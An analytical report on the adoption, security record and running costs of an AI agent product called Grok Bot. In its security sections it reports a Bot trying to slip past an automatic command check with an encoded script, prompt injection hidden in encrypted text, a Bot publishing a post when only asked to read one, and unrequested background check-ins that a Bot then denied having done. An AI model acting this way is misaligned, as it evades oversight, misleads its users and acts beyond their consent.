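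A sample this large can measure even a tiny share fairly well. If all 260,000 people answered in that quarter, about 450 of them paid for Grok, and the margin of error for a random sample would be about 0.016 percentage points. Paid demand in the US had barely changed in a year. But the survey's share seems low given Fortune's count of 1.9 million SuperGrok subscribers worldwide. Even 0.174% of the entire US population, including children and people who don't use AI, is about 590,000. Either most of Grok's subscribers lived outside the US or the survey missed many US subscribers.

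No published survey seems to have included a question that names Grok Bot, and an ordinary opinion poll would be far too small to measure its use. If half of the 800,000 paid weekly users in October lived in the US, they would be about 0.12% of the population, or roughly one person in a poll of 1,000. A survey the size of Recon's would include about 300 of these users, but the question would still need careful wording, because a programmer who uses Grok Bot through a Cursor subscription may truthfully say that they don't pay for Grok.

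Estimates show that daily use of the Grok app rose and then fell. In *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* (2026), Apptopia estimated that the app's daily use worldwide grew 56% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but warned that Grok was losing users at a high rate. By early July, average daily users had fallen 28% since April, and the app's market share had dropped from 10.6% in May to 8.7% in June, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*, which cited a Seeking Alpha report on Apptopia's data.

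A Grok feature that let people virtually undress others in photographs probably exaggerated both movements. Downloads peaked at more than 20 million in January, after Grok added the feature, by AppMagic's estimate. The company later restricted it, and April downloads were about 8.3 million. Many of the people who left in the spring may have come only for that feature.

Sensor Tower's estimates show a much smaller decline. Barchart (2026) reported that monthly users in April and May were 5% below the previous quarter, and downloads were 22% below a year earlier. The two firms may simply disagree, but monthly users can also fall slightly while daily users fall sharply if people keep the app and open it less often. A similar decline in daily use of Grok Bot could be missed in a count of its weekly users.

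These app estimates exclude Grok Bot, which has its own app, but they suggest that SpaceX could not count on a growing chatbot audience to supply the agent's users.

### Government and business customers

Large organisations had taken up Grok even less. Reuters, in *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story*, reviewed the US government's 2025 inventory of how its agencies use AI. Of the more than 400 entries that named a supplier, three involved xAI or Grok, compared with 234 for technology based on OpenAI's models, 33 for Google's and 26 for Anthropic's.

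An agency could buy Grok for 42 cents, so price was not the obstacle. But the inventory lists kinds of use, so a trial in one office counts as much as a tool for a whole department. Many entries have no supplier listed, and the inventory excluded the Pentagon, which had a $200 million contract with xAI. Government buyers are slow and need security approvals that xAI was still seeking in May 2026. Their choices in 2025 are a poor guide to how a small company would respond to Grok Bot a year later.

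Three other sources cover businesses, and their results look further apart than they are:

- Enterprise Technology Research asked about 500 people about their companies in March. IBTimes UK reported that 7% said their company used Grok and planned to continue, up from 4% a year earlier. For Claude, the share was 48%.
- Ramp's payment data showed 3% of businesses paying xAI, Fortune reported in June. Anthropic and OpenAI were each at 40%.
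- Netskope, which monitors how its corporate customers connect to AI services, told Reuters that 2 in every 1,000 users used Grok, down from a peak of 5.

A company with 1,000 employees, two of whom use Grok, could count as a full adopter in the survey and in the payment data but as only 0.2% in a measure of individual employees like Netskope's. Netskope also found that employees who used Grok spent less than half as much time on it as ChatGPT users spent on ChatGPT. Its approach would suit Grok Bot well because monitoring company network traffic would detect the desktop app, which phone-based estimates miss, though it would not show how much work the Bots did after the employee disconnected.

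These results don't contradict Shotwell's remark that businesses were Grok Bot's fastest-growing category, partly because surveys about Grok don't count the business customers Cursor already had when it joined SpaceX. Since so few companies used Grok itself, Cursor's customers probably made up a large share of Grok Bot's early business users.

### What business payments can show

Payment records avoid some weaknesses of surveys because they don't depend on what people remember or how they understand a question. Ramp's AI index draws on data from more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a business as an adopter if it paid for any AI product or service that month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). By that measure, 55.9% had adopted AI in September. In a McKinsey survey from May and June, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI. Part of the gap comes from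 different samples, but companies can also use free AI tools, which don't appear in payment records.

Grok Bot use is unusually hard to detect in payment records of this kind. A company that bought Cursor seats in July and started using Bots in September would have made the same payments throughout. The free fortnight for corporate customers produced no payments. If a company's bill rose, the extra money might have gone on Bots or on more coding with Cursor.

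Total AI spending doesn't help measure Grok Bot's use either, probably because the agent is too small to affect the total. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, found that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% in October, when Grok Bot was growing many times faster. Kharazian also estimated that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from business customers. If Grok Bot's business use is anywhere near as concentrated, a few hundred companies could matter more to SpaceX than most of the agent's 800,000 weekly users.

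Looking for new customers is a more promising approach. Ramp publishes a monthly ranking of the software suppliers its customers have started buying from, which *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) introduced as a way to spot market trends. If Grok Bot is attracting businesses with no earlier connection to SpaceX, the number of companies paying SpaceX or Cursor for the first time should have risen faster after 26 August than before. Some of those companies would have come for Cursor's editor anyway, so the change in the rate matters more than the total.

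## Reports from people and companies using it

The most detailed account of Grok Bot at work comes from SpaceX. Independent users have published shorter accounts, mostly after about a week of use, and security researchers have studied what the agent does with the access people give it.

### SpaceX's customer support

SpaceX began merging its customer support team with Cursor's on 14 August and rebuilt the combined operation around Grok Bot. According to SpaceXSI's account, published on 22 September, staff introduced the agent in stages. At first it worked on tickets as though it were responsible for them, but it could write only internal notes, and a person had to approve every change it made. This let staff check whether it had understood a problem and proposed the right next step before any customer was affected.

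As the results became more reliable, the team added an evaluation and a step-by-step record, called a trace, to every run. When a job went wrong, they could find the step that caused the problem and fix it. The support Bot now writes to customers too.

SpaceX says it hired nobody to handle the 175% rise in support tickets but "might have hired 200 additional people otherwise". It also says it has resolved tickets for "as low as $0.20 to $0.30" each, compared with the $1 to $4 that other AI support tools charge.

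The staged introduction is sensible, and another company could copy it. The numbers are weaker evidence because SpaceX sells the product and wrote the account, and there was no comparison group, such as a second team handling similar tickets without Grok Bot.

The 200 avoided hires are an estimate, and probably a generous one. Tickets rose 175%, so if staff had to grow in proportion, 200 new people would imply an original team of about 114. A team of 40 would have needed only 70 more. SpaceX also published the account 39 days after the merger began, and few companies could recruit and train 200 people in that time. Without Grok Bot, customers would probably have waited longer, or SpaceX would have used a different AI tool.

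The cost comparison has similar problems. "As low as" describes the best result, not the average. The other tools charge only for tickets they resolve, but Grok Bot uses up its owner's allowance whether or not it succeeds. Suppose it uses $0.25 of that allowance on each ticket and resolves half of them, and an employee who costs $30 an hour spends a minute checking every ticket. The cost per resolved ticket is then $1.50, within the range SpaceX gives for its competitors. Grok Bot may still be cheaper, since staff may have to check the other tools' work as well. To find out, a company could randomly assign similar tickets to Grok Bot and a rival, then compare the full cost and the number of customers who had to write again.

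*Using Grok Bot to detect and respond to incidents* (Bowie and Hopkinson, 2026) gives a narrower and more persuasive example. On 18 September, a product fault left many customers waiting for the same answer. One Bot cleared 204 of their tickets in about ten minutes, with a support engineer reviewing and approving the batch. Individual replies would have taken hours. A standard bulk reply would presumably have been just as fast, but the team would have had much less control over who received it.

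If the ten minutes included the engineer's review, the engineer had about three seconds per ticket. That is enough time to check a list but not to read 204 conversations. "Human approval" at this stage can therefore involve much less checking than it did when staff approved each change separately.

### Other business uses

SpaceX has published similar accounts of three more of its departments. *Your next sales teammate should be a Grok Bot* (Wang, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes how sales representatives first built their own Bots. The department then built three shared ones, which research customers, prepare quotes and help review unusual contract terms. *Giving every team a data scientist with Grok Bot* (Xu, 2026) describes a Bot built to query the company's data warehouse because a small team of data scientists couldn't answer everyone's questions.

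The accounting department has five Bots, which handle the work from opening a customer's account to collecting payment. They appear on its organisation chart under human managers. *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) says the department can take on more work "without increasing headcount at the same rate", a more modest claim than the support team's.

These accounts make it credible that Grok Bot can do many kinds of office work. But SpaceX's employees can ask the people who built the product for help, and they have more reason than most customers to keep trying when it fails. No named outside business seems to have published comparable results.

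Outsiders have mostly published instructions. ChatPRD's *Create the Support Bot* explains how to set up a Bot that checks support inboxes every hour and asks for approval before it gives a refund. Hutchinson (2026) reported in October, in *X's Grok bots get analytic search capabilities*, that marketing staff could have Bots search posts on X for mentions of a brand and send a weekly summary. Copes listed daily research, staff onboarding, website testing and office administration among the jobs people were giving their Bots in August. He recommended ordinary code for tasks with fixed rules and advised against giving a Bot a vague job with high stakes.

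### What independent users found

Early praise for Grok Bot came from a favourable sample. Constellation Research wrote at launch that SpaceX had evidently given some people early access and had "not surprisingly landed glowing reviews" on X. Established outlets have mostly explained the product. For example, *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot is in early beta* (Godwin, 2026), which Engadget published in September, is a guide to trying it. The more informative tests come from bloggers and newsletters.

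The best record is *Grok Bot after 67 real jobs*, by the blogger VelvetShark. VelvetShark had used OpenClaw, a free agent that people run on their own machines, every day since January, and moved the same work to Grok Bot for five days. A "job" had to have an outcome the blogger could check.

| Outcome | Jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finished without help | 40 | 60% |
| Finished after help | 14 | 21% |
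| Partly finished | 5 | 7% |
| Failed or cancelled | 8 | 12% |

VelvetShark also reports that 50 of the 67 jobs ran without intervention. Only 40 of those 50 were finished, and the other ten failed or stopped partway.

The jobs ranged from finding a jewellery repair shop to preparing for client calls and tidying an archive of nearly 4,000 notes. Research went well. When a data source broke partway through one job, the Bot reported that it was stuck instead of inventing the missing numbers. The worst problems came from the cloud computer. X blocked the Bot's login, apparently because it came from a data centre, even though X and Grok Bot belong to the same company. The computer also lost installed software twice, without warning, after an update or restart.

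The blogger VelvetShark found Grok Bot good enough for research, monitoring and work with files, but not for complex coding, and kept OpenClaw running alongside it. VelvetShark would not pay $200 a month for Grok Bot alone. But Cursor Ultra included it, so VelvetShark cancelled a Claude subscription and bought Cursor Ultra for the same price. Grok Bot was only part of the reason SpaceX gained this paying customer.

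A reviewer at the digital agency Mostly Serious paid $300 for a month's access and went back to OpenAI's Codex after a week. Mostly Serious' *Early Impressions of Grok Bot* praises the product's design and recommends it as a first agent for people who have only used chatbots, but the reviewer found it inaccurate. Within ten minutes, the agent got a person's gender wrong, named a barely involved client contact as the leader of a project, and reported that the agency was a finalist for work it had heard nothing about. Small errors like these accumulate over a long job, and the user may have to check everything. The reviewer would have counted as a weekly user during the test and could have remained a subscriber for three weeks after giving up on the product.

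The newsletter Latent Space published a more favourable account, based on about five days with a Cursor Pro+ plan. The reviewer logged a Bot in to Freshdesk, a customer-support service, and had it check for new tickets every fifteen minutes. Other Bots prepared a daily news brief and combined a work calendar with a personal one. The reviewer used Grok Bot every day for administration and similar tasks, but it did not become their main agent.

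The same reviewer disliked the automatic choice of model. Users couldn't pick a small, fast model for a simple task and a stronger one for a hard task. They also couldn't start a fresh conversation to clear out old material, so unrelated jobs piled up in the same thread. Automatic selection probably suits most office workers, because choosing models is a chore. The lack of choice matters more to programmers, who were a large part of the early audience and are used to choosing for themselves.

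The most enthusiastic account, debbie.codes' *Grok Bot Just Dropped and I Had to Try It*, is also the least tested. It describes Bots that posted to LinkedIn, closed old GitHub issues and helped with email soon after launch. This is good evidence that a new user could get real work done quickly, but it can't show whether that user was still using the product in October.

All these reviewers were comfortable with technology, and no test lasted much more than a week. They also tested the beta, before SpaceX announced the use of outside models and released version 1.0, so some of their complaints may be out of date. In discussion elsewhere, InfoQ (2026) similarly found that people were most interested in handing over complete tasks rather than single steps.

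There seems to be no published controlled test of Grok Bot itself. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Grok 4.6, the model that VelvetShark's Bots used, 5 points above its predecessor on a general index. According to a passage quoted in *Grok Bot* (Tsai, 2026), that placed SpaceX level with OpenAI and behind only Anthropic. But a model can do well on test questions while the agent built on it fails to log in to a website. A proper test would give Grok Bot and its rivals the same accounts and the same hundred office jobs, then have the results marked by people who didn't know which agent had done each job.

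### Access and approval

To do these jobs, Grok Bot needs access to email, calendars and work accounts, and sometimes a payment method. Constellation Research noted that SpaceX encrypts the cloud computer's data and lets users opt out of training on their data. The version for large companies adds access controls, network controls and audit tools, according to GadgetBond.

Those measures protect customers from one another, but they don't separate a single customer's Bots. Copes explains that, according to SpaceX's documentation, a customer's Bots all share one computer and only their screens are separate. VelvetShark quotes the documentation's warning: "Do not use separate Bots as a security boundary."

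Safety therefore depends heavily on the user's approval of sensitive actions and on Auto Review, the automatic check on commands. Auto Review blocked something in about ten of VelvetShark's 67 jobs, including an upload that would have made private data public. Once, a Bot tried to get around the check by writing a script in encoded form, and Auto Review blocked that too. VelvetShark found the blocks annoying but judged every one to be right.

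Approval also failed when the blogger VelvetShark asked a Bot to read one post on X, and it ran the wrong command and published a post from VelvetShark's account. VelvetShark deleted the post within minutes, then had a Bot build an extra block on publishing. A later post also went live from a routine that the app listed as interrupted, and VelvetShark never found out which process had published it. Neither post did much harm, but a similar mistake with a payment or a client's contract could be expensive.

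The risk is greater when somebody tries to mislead the agent. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is working on as text, and can't always tell one from the other. For example, a fake invoice might contain an instruction to forward recent bank statements to a certain address. An accounts clerk would be suspicious, but an agent might follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

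In August, Arntz (2026) reported in *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* that researchers had hidden such instructions in encrypted text to get them past AI assistants' safeguards. That work concerned the Grok chatbot, not Grok Bot, but an attack on an agent that is logged in to someone's email could do more harm. If the forged invoice did mislead a Bot, a user who read the draft email would probably notice the strange address, but one who had given the Bot standing permission to send email, or who approved messages in batches, might not.

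### Security findings and incidents

Requiring approval for changes doesn't stop a Bot from revealing information it is allowed to read. *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reported in October that the agent had exposed chief executive Shane Mac's bank balances and spending to colleagues. Mac had connected it to a bank account, and the data leaked because the Bots shared a computer. SpaceXSI promises users of a shared team Bot private conversations, but these are little help if the Bot also has access to a private bank login.

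The security firm Profero found eight weaknesses in Grok Bot, according to וואלה's *סכנה* (2026), an Israeli press report from 9 November. Attackers might have been able to use them to take control of a user's work environment remotely and steal sensitive information. The report describes what an attack could do, which is not evidence that anyone had carried one out.

Another security firm, NewCore, studied how Grok Bot normally works. The agent runs background check-ins, looking through connected apps without a request from its user. Two Bots linked to NewCore employees' accounts made 31 requests in five days to services including calendars, email, Slack and GitHub, according to *Des bots Grok installés sur les ordinateurs des employés*, a French report on the study. That is about three a day for each Bot.

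Ubergizmo's *A Bug Or A Feature?* (2026) explains why users might not notice the check-ins. A short message during setup mentions that the Bot keeps working while the user is away, but it soon scrolls off the screen, and users aren't asked for consent. The check-ins leave no record in the chat. Telling a Bot in the chat to stop them had no effect, and when the researchers asked about them, it replied that it had done nothing. The model probably had no record of the check-ins when it answered, but its reply was still misleading. The Bots did ask for permission before changing anything.

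NewCore reported the problem on 4 November. Eight days later, a setting appeared that lets team administrators turn off the check-ins, which remain on by default. SpaceX did not respond to requests for comment. *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* (קאהאן, 2026) covers three Israeli studies of security and privacy failures in Grok products, including agents that tried to access email and calendars after users had refused.

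The check-ins could also inflate the user figures. Unlike routines, they run without any setup by the user, so if SpaceX counted them as use, people who had abandoned their Bots would still look active. There is no evidence that SpaceX counts them this way, and they may have run less often in September.

### Why some people decline

Some commentators avoid Grok Bot because of the company behind it. Michael Tsai, a Mac software developer, wrote in September that he did not trust xAI or Meta with his data. He also quoted Dare Obasanjo, a technology commentator, who had heard good things about Grok Bot from people he takes seriously but would not use it "as a point of principle". Obasanjo called the product "MechaHitler", a name the Grok chatbot gave itself in a series of antisemitic posts in July 2025.

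Grok Build, SpaceX's coding tool, has given people a more recent reason to distrust how the company handles data. In July, Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that in one test the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of a user's data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Musk promised to delete everything that users had uploaded. Mostly Serious pointed out that customers can't verify the deletion, and gave privacy as one of its reasons for leaving Grok Bot. In November, *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) reported that a flaw in Grok Build had exposed sensitive data from thousands of users, including SpaceX's own AI division.

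Grok Build is a different product, so its failures don't show that Grok Bot has the same flaws. They are still relevant to someone deciding whether to give the same company access to their inbox.

Tsai expected most people to "throw caution to the wind" because they want the results. SpaceX's counts grew from September to October, which is consistent with that. But the latest count is from early October, before the Profero and NewCore findings became public, so it can't show whether those findings have deterred anyone.

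## What serving the users costs SpaceX

On 1 November, Musk wrote on X, "The cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue." He was answering a subscriber who had run out of agent work four days early. SpaceX has published neither the cost nor the revenue, so outsiders have to judge the claim from how agents work, what the plans charge, and the financial accounts of SpaceX's AI division as a whole.

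### Why an agent costs more to run than a chatbot

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces that are usually a little shorter than a word. The compute a job needs depends mainly on the model's size and the number of tokens it handles. A chatbot answering a simple question might read 2,000 tokens and write a few hundred.

An agent calls its model again at every step. Each time, the model reads the goal, the Bot's instructions and stored memory, and a record of the work so far, which keeps getting longer. If the model starts with *s* tokens and every step adds *r* more, then over a job of *k* steps it reads

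*ks* + *rk*(*k* − 1)/2 tokens.

If a job starts with 10,000 tokens, adds 2,000 at each step and takes 30 steps, the model reads about 1.17 million tokens, nearly 600 times as many as the chatbot did. If the job takes 60 steps, the total is about 4.1 million, because the model rereads a much longer record in the later steps. Developers can reduce the cost by summarising old steps or by storing the results of processing text that hasn't changed. But even if the cost fell by 90%, the 30-step job would still cost dozens of times as much as the chatbot's answer.

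Grok Bot also needs a computer in a data centre, which SpaceXAI describes as "always on". The computer takes up storage while the Bots are idle, and memory too unless SpaceX suspends it. Several Bots can work at once, and those in a group chat have to read one another's messages. SpaceX also has to pay when it sends part of a job to an outside model such as Claude.

The biggest difference from a chatbot may be that an agent can work without its user. A chatbot's workload is limited by how much its user can type and read. A Bot that checks an inbox every fifteen minutes, as one reviewer's did, runs 2,880 times in a 30-day month. The background check-ins that NewCore found add work that nobody requested.

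### Why a flat price loses money on heavy users

SpaceX's monthly profit on a subscriber is roughly

*p* − *f* − *cn*,

where *p* is the price of the plan, *f* is the fixed cost of the cloud computer, *c* is the average cost of a job and *n* is the number of jobs. The price stays the same however many jobs the subscriber's Bots do, so SpaceX starts losing money when *n* exceeds (*p* − *f*)/*c*.

Suppose the computer costs $3 a month and each job costs $0.25, the midpoint of the $0.20 to $0.30 that SpaceXSI gave as its lowest cost for a support ticket. SpaceX would break even on a $30 subscriber at 108 jobs a month, or about five per working day. A subscriber whose Bots do 20 jobs a month would cost $8 to serve, leaving SpaceX with $22, while one whose Bots do 400 would cost $103, a loss of $73.

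Whether SpaceX makes money therefore depends on the mix of users. With 80 light users and 20 heavy ones, it would make $300 a month, but with 75 and 25, it would lose $175. Musk told investors in October that people were using Grok Bot more each week. That is a good sign for demand, but as Osmonbekov pointed out, it raises SpaceX's costs without necessarily raising what those people pay.

A usage allowance limits the loss by capping *n*. Companies can set a generous cap if they expect most subscribers to stay well below it. Serving a subscriber who uses the full allowance can cost far more than the subscription price. TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) cites a June analysis of OpenAI's $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, which found that full use could be equivalent to $14,000 of API charges. API prices presumably include a profit margin, so OpenAI's own cost would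 be lower, but even a tenth of that amount would be seven times the subscription price.

Generous allowances are riskier for SpaceX with an agent than with a service people have to operate themselves, because a Bot with a few frequent routines can use up its owner's allowance without further effort from the owner.

### The dispute over usage allowances

Subscribers began complaining in the last week of October that their weekly allowances were running out much faster than before. Musk answered one person who had asked for a reset and written, "Normally I don't even reach 100%", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became 'unsustainably high'*. Some people said they had hit the limit without giving their Bots any heavy work. Others complained that SpaceX had not warned them, and many called the change an "indirect rug pull".

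The French technology site Begeek reported that some subscribers woke up over the Halloween weekend to find that their recorded use had jumped from 50% to 100% of their allowance, although they had not used Grok Bot overnight. TechSpot described one user whose use went from 56% to 100% in an hour, another who said SpaceX had halved the cap, and a third who estimated that Grok Bot had become three times as expensive.

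Halving the allowance partway through the week would produce these jumps. Someone who had used 50% of the old allowance would have used 100% of the new one, and someone at 56% would be over the limit.

The request that Musk answered suggests a slightly larger cut. If that subscriber's Bots normally used almost all of the allowance, spread evenly over the week, they would have used about 43% of it after three days. For them to run out by then, the new allowance could have been at most about 43% of the old one. The person who found Grok Bot three times as expensive was describing a cut of two-thirds.

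A cut in the allowance of between a half and two-thirds would therefore explain most of the complaints, at least for some plans. This is a rough estimate based on a handful of unhappy subscribers. Those whose allowance still lasted the week had no reason to post about it, and some who did post may have forgotten about a routine running overnight.

Musk's reply did not say directly that SpaceX had cut the allowances. Begeek took it as confirmation that the jumps were not a bug, but IBTimes UK's *Grok Bot Users Say Limits Hit 100% Overnight* (2026) noted that Musk hadn't clarified whether the problem involved limits, accounting or display errors. That is a fair reading of his words, but a deliberate cut is by far the most likely explanation, because when a customer asked him about a missing allowance, Musk gave a financial reason and did not mention a fault. SpaceX could have lowered the cap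 or started deducting more of the allowance for each job, which would have looked the same to subscribers.

Musk also did not say how large the change was, whether it was permanent or which plans it covered. When another user complained, he asked whether upgrading to a plan with a higher limit would be too expensive. Upgrades help SpaceX only if serving the larger allowance costs less than the plan's price. The $100 plan brings in 3.3 times as much as the $30 plan. If it came with five times the allowance and a heavy user exhausted it, SpaceX could lose more on that person than it did on the $30 plan.

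His use of the past tense, "was unsustainably high", suggests that he thought the problem was already under control. This could be because of the cut itself or the efficiency gains in Grok Bot 1.0, which SpaceXSI announced the next day without giving a figure. That version also lets Bots look for unfinished work and offer to do it, which probably increases the number of jobs. If each job needed 30% less compute but people accepted 50% more jobs, total compute would rise by 5%.

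SpaceX does not seem to have published new allowances or changed its plan prices since then.

The cut could lower the daily user count while barely changing the weekly count at first. Someone whose allowance runs out on Wednesday is still a weekly user, but their Bots stop working for the rest of the week. The outside estimate of 600,000 daily users is for 26 October, around the time the complaints began, so it is probably too early to show much of an effect.

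### How much the subscriptions could bring in

If each of the 800,000 paid weekly users in October paid $30 a month, SpaceX would receive $24 million a month. At $200 each, it would receive $160 million. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion for the AI division. Three months of Grok Bot subscriptions would be about 1% of that at the lower price and 6% at the higher one.

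Grok Bot's actual share of third-quarter revenue must have been smaller, because the product was on sale for only 51 days of the quarter and had fewer users. Even if 418,000 people had paid from launch day, its share would have been about 0.3% to 2%.

Both calculations can overstate revenue from Grok Bot because they count the whole price of a plan. *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps growing* (Parvez, 2026) describes a "jumble of subscription plans", and each plan also includes something else, such as Cursor's editor, the Grok chatbot or features on X. The calculations also leave out people who subscribed for Grok Bot but didn't use it that week, and any extra agent work that users bought, which can make the estimates too low.

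It is more useful to compare the money SpaceX gained by adding Grok Bot with the cost of running it for everyone. If a fifth of the 800,000 users had subscribed at $30 a month because of Grok Bot, and the rest would have paid for their plans anyway, the new revenue would be $4.8 million a month, or $6 per user. At $0.25 a job, that would cover 24 jobs per user a month, or about one every working day, not counting the cost of cloud computers.

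Musk did not say which revenue he was comparing with the cost. If he meant only the part of the plan price that SpaceX credits to Grok Bot, a plan could be profitable overall even though its agent lost money. SpaceX was in a worse position if he meant the full price.

### The third-quarter accounts

SpaceX reports its AI business as a single segment, now called Super Intelligence, which also includes X. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) breaks down the segment's figures from the company's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. SiliconANGLE (2026) has the best summary of the previous quarter.

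| AI division | July to September 2026 | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $7.56 billion | $2.56 billion in the previous quarter | Gerut |
| Revenue from solutions and infrastructure | $7.02 billion | 93% of the division's revenue | EconoTimes |
| Revenue from advertising | $0.54 billion | 7% of the division's revenue | EconoTimes |
| Operating profit | $431 million | $1.26 billion loss in the previous quarter | Osmonbekov; SiliconANGLE |
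| Capital spending | $16.4 billion | 84% of SpaceX's total | Osmonbekov |

SpaceX includes Grok Bot's revenue in its "solutions and infrastructure" division, along with Cursor's revenue and the rent that other companies pay to use SpaceX's data centres. It attributed the division's growth over the year mainly to new cloud agreements, the purchase of Cursor and wider use of Grok.

Leasing was almost certainly the largest of these. SiliconANGLE reported that newly signed cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the division's $2.56 billion in the second quarter. That left about $1 billion from everything else. Even if everything else had doubled by the third quarter with Cursor's help, leasing would have brought in more than $5.5 billion that quarter.

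Readers can therefore learn very little about Grok Bot from the operating profit. A $100 million loss on Grok Bot would have equaled 1.4% of the division's costs for the quarter, which were about $7.1 billion, and profit from leasing could easily have hidden it. Begeek noted that one-off costs from buying Cursor also reduced the profit by $1.2 billion. Without them, it would have been about $1.6 billion.

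Capital spending pays for assets that last for years, such as buildings and chips. Accountants spread the cost over the assets' useful life, so it doesn't reduce operating profit all at once. If everything the division bought in the third quarter lasted five years, those purchases would add about $820 million to its costs each quarter over that period. That is nearly twice the operating profit the division reported, so its revenue has to keep growing for it to stay profitable.

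SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the SEC, lists $51.3 billion of cash at the end of September, about twice as much as at the end of 2025. SpaceX could afford to subsidise 800,000 users for a long time if it wanted to. Musk's word "unsustainably" therefore makes more sense as a judgement about how the company should use its compute than as a warning that it is about to run out of money.

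### Leasing compute or using it for Grok Bot

SpaceX can use a chip to run Grok Bot or rent it to another company, but not both at once. The full cost of using it for Grok Bot therefore includes the rent SpaceX gives up, as well as the electricity and the wear on the equipment.

Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month in rent once it has all the capacity it ordered, which should happen in December, and Google pays about $800 million a month. Faisal (2026), in *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, attributes these figures to a New York Times report of 23 November. Together the payments come to $11.7 billion a quarter, over 50% more than the whole AI division earned from July to September. Anthropic's payment alone would be about 19 times what 800,000 Grok Bot subscriptions would bring in at $200 a month each, or 129 times at $30.

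*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that this leasing already provides more than half of SpaceX's revenue. That can't have been true in the third quarter, when the entire AI division made up 52% of revenue and solutions and infrastructure made up 48%. It is plausible from December, when Anthropic pays the full amount.

On the October earnings call, Musk said SpaceX aimed to split its compute "50-50" between its own AI products and other companies. Osmonbekov reported that Musk also said demand could change the balance and that Grok Bot might eventually use most of the division's compute. Twelve days after the call, Musk explained to a subscriber why Grok Bot cost too much.

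These statements are compatible if Musk expects Grok Bot to become much cheaper to run or to bring in much more revenue. But he also told analysts that companies were asking SpaceX for compute "relentlessly" and renewing their contracts at higher prices. He said it was "not impossible" that next year compute would pay for itself within six months.

It would be hard for Grok Bot to match that. If $1 billion of equipment paid for itself in six months, it would bring in about $167 million a month. To earn as much from the same equipment, Grok Bot would need about 830,000 subscribers paying $200 a month or 5.6 million paying $30, and the equipment would have to serve them all. The six-month figure is optimistic, and it comes from someone with compute to rent out. If the payback period were two years, Grok Bot would need a quarter as many subscribers.

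By late November, Musk had told staff that the money each chip earned mattered most, not a model's benchmark scores, and that companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt. This is a secondhand account of a private discussion, which three people familiar with the matter described to The New York Times. Udinmwen added that SpaceX had sidelined some internal projects, including Grok Imagine, and that Musk had warned engineers they could lose their jobs for wasting chips.

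SpaceX still has good reasons to give Grok Bot some compute. Most of the rent comes from two of its AI competitors, which may need less of its compute when their agreements end around 2029. If Grok Bot succeeds, SpaceX will have its own use for the data centres.

Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, made a related argument in October, according to EconoTimes. He thinks the AI investment boom ultimately depends on businesses outside the technology sector paying for AI. SpaceX can look for those customers directly through Grok Bot, whereas it relies on Anthropic and Google to find them when it leases to those companies. SpaceX did not disclose in its filing how much of the division's revenue comes from customers outside the technology sector.

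SpaceX could also run some of Grok Bot's work on chips that would otherwise be idle. A routine that prepares a weekly report can usually wait until three in the morning, when fewer people are using SpaceX's other products. Running it then would cost much less than running a job that somebody is waiting for, unless SpaceX could rent out the same chips around the clock.

### Falling costs and rising use

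Agents may become much cheaper to run. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts in October that the company's assistant, Muse, was costly to run, but Meta expects to make its use of compute ten times as efficient within a year, as Osmonbekov reported.

If SpaceX managed the same with Grok Bot, the cost of a given job would fall by about 17% a month. If nothing else changed, SpaceX would stop losing money in less than four months on a subscriber who cost it twice as much as they paid. But if that person's Bots did 21% more work every month, the extra work would cancel out the savings.

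Nobody outside SpaceX knows how fast use per person is growing. It could easily have grown by more than 21% a month during the autumn, when new users were still finding jobs to give their Bots. Growth at that rate is unlikely to last a year, which would mean Bots doing ten times as much work for each person. Allowances also limit how much each person can use. Musk's problem therefore looks temporary, at least for people whose Bots do the same few jobs every week.

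But Grok Bot's costs may well fall more slowly than that. Meta has only set a target, and SpaceX keeps moving to better models because its customers want Bots that make fewer mistakes, so an old model that costs a tenth as much is little help if nobody wants to use it. A more efficient model also doesn't make the cloud computer cheaper. And while other companies are bidding up the rent on SpaceX's chips, each hour of compute Grok Bot uses becomes more expensive, even if it needs fewer hours for each job.

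Meta and SpaceX built their agents separately and charge for them differently, but within three months of launch both found them expensive to run. This suggests that the high cost comes mostly from how agents work and less from anything specific to Grok Bot.

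## How the count compares with other agents

Meta's Muse has several times as many users as Grok Bot by every published measure, but the multiple varies because the companies selling agents in the autumn of 2026 counted different things. Muse is free, while nearly everyone in SpaceX's October count had a paid plan.

### The published counts

Meta launched Muse on 8 September, four weeks after Grok Bot's launch. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal agent "built for everyone". People use it mostly for shopping, and by late October it was still available only in the US and Canada.

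The Muse figures most comparable to SpaceX's come from internal Meta data. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reported that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. Hutchinson (2026) covered the first figure on 1 October in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*.

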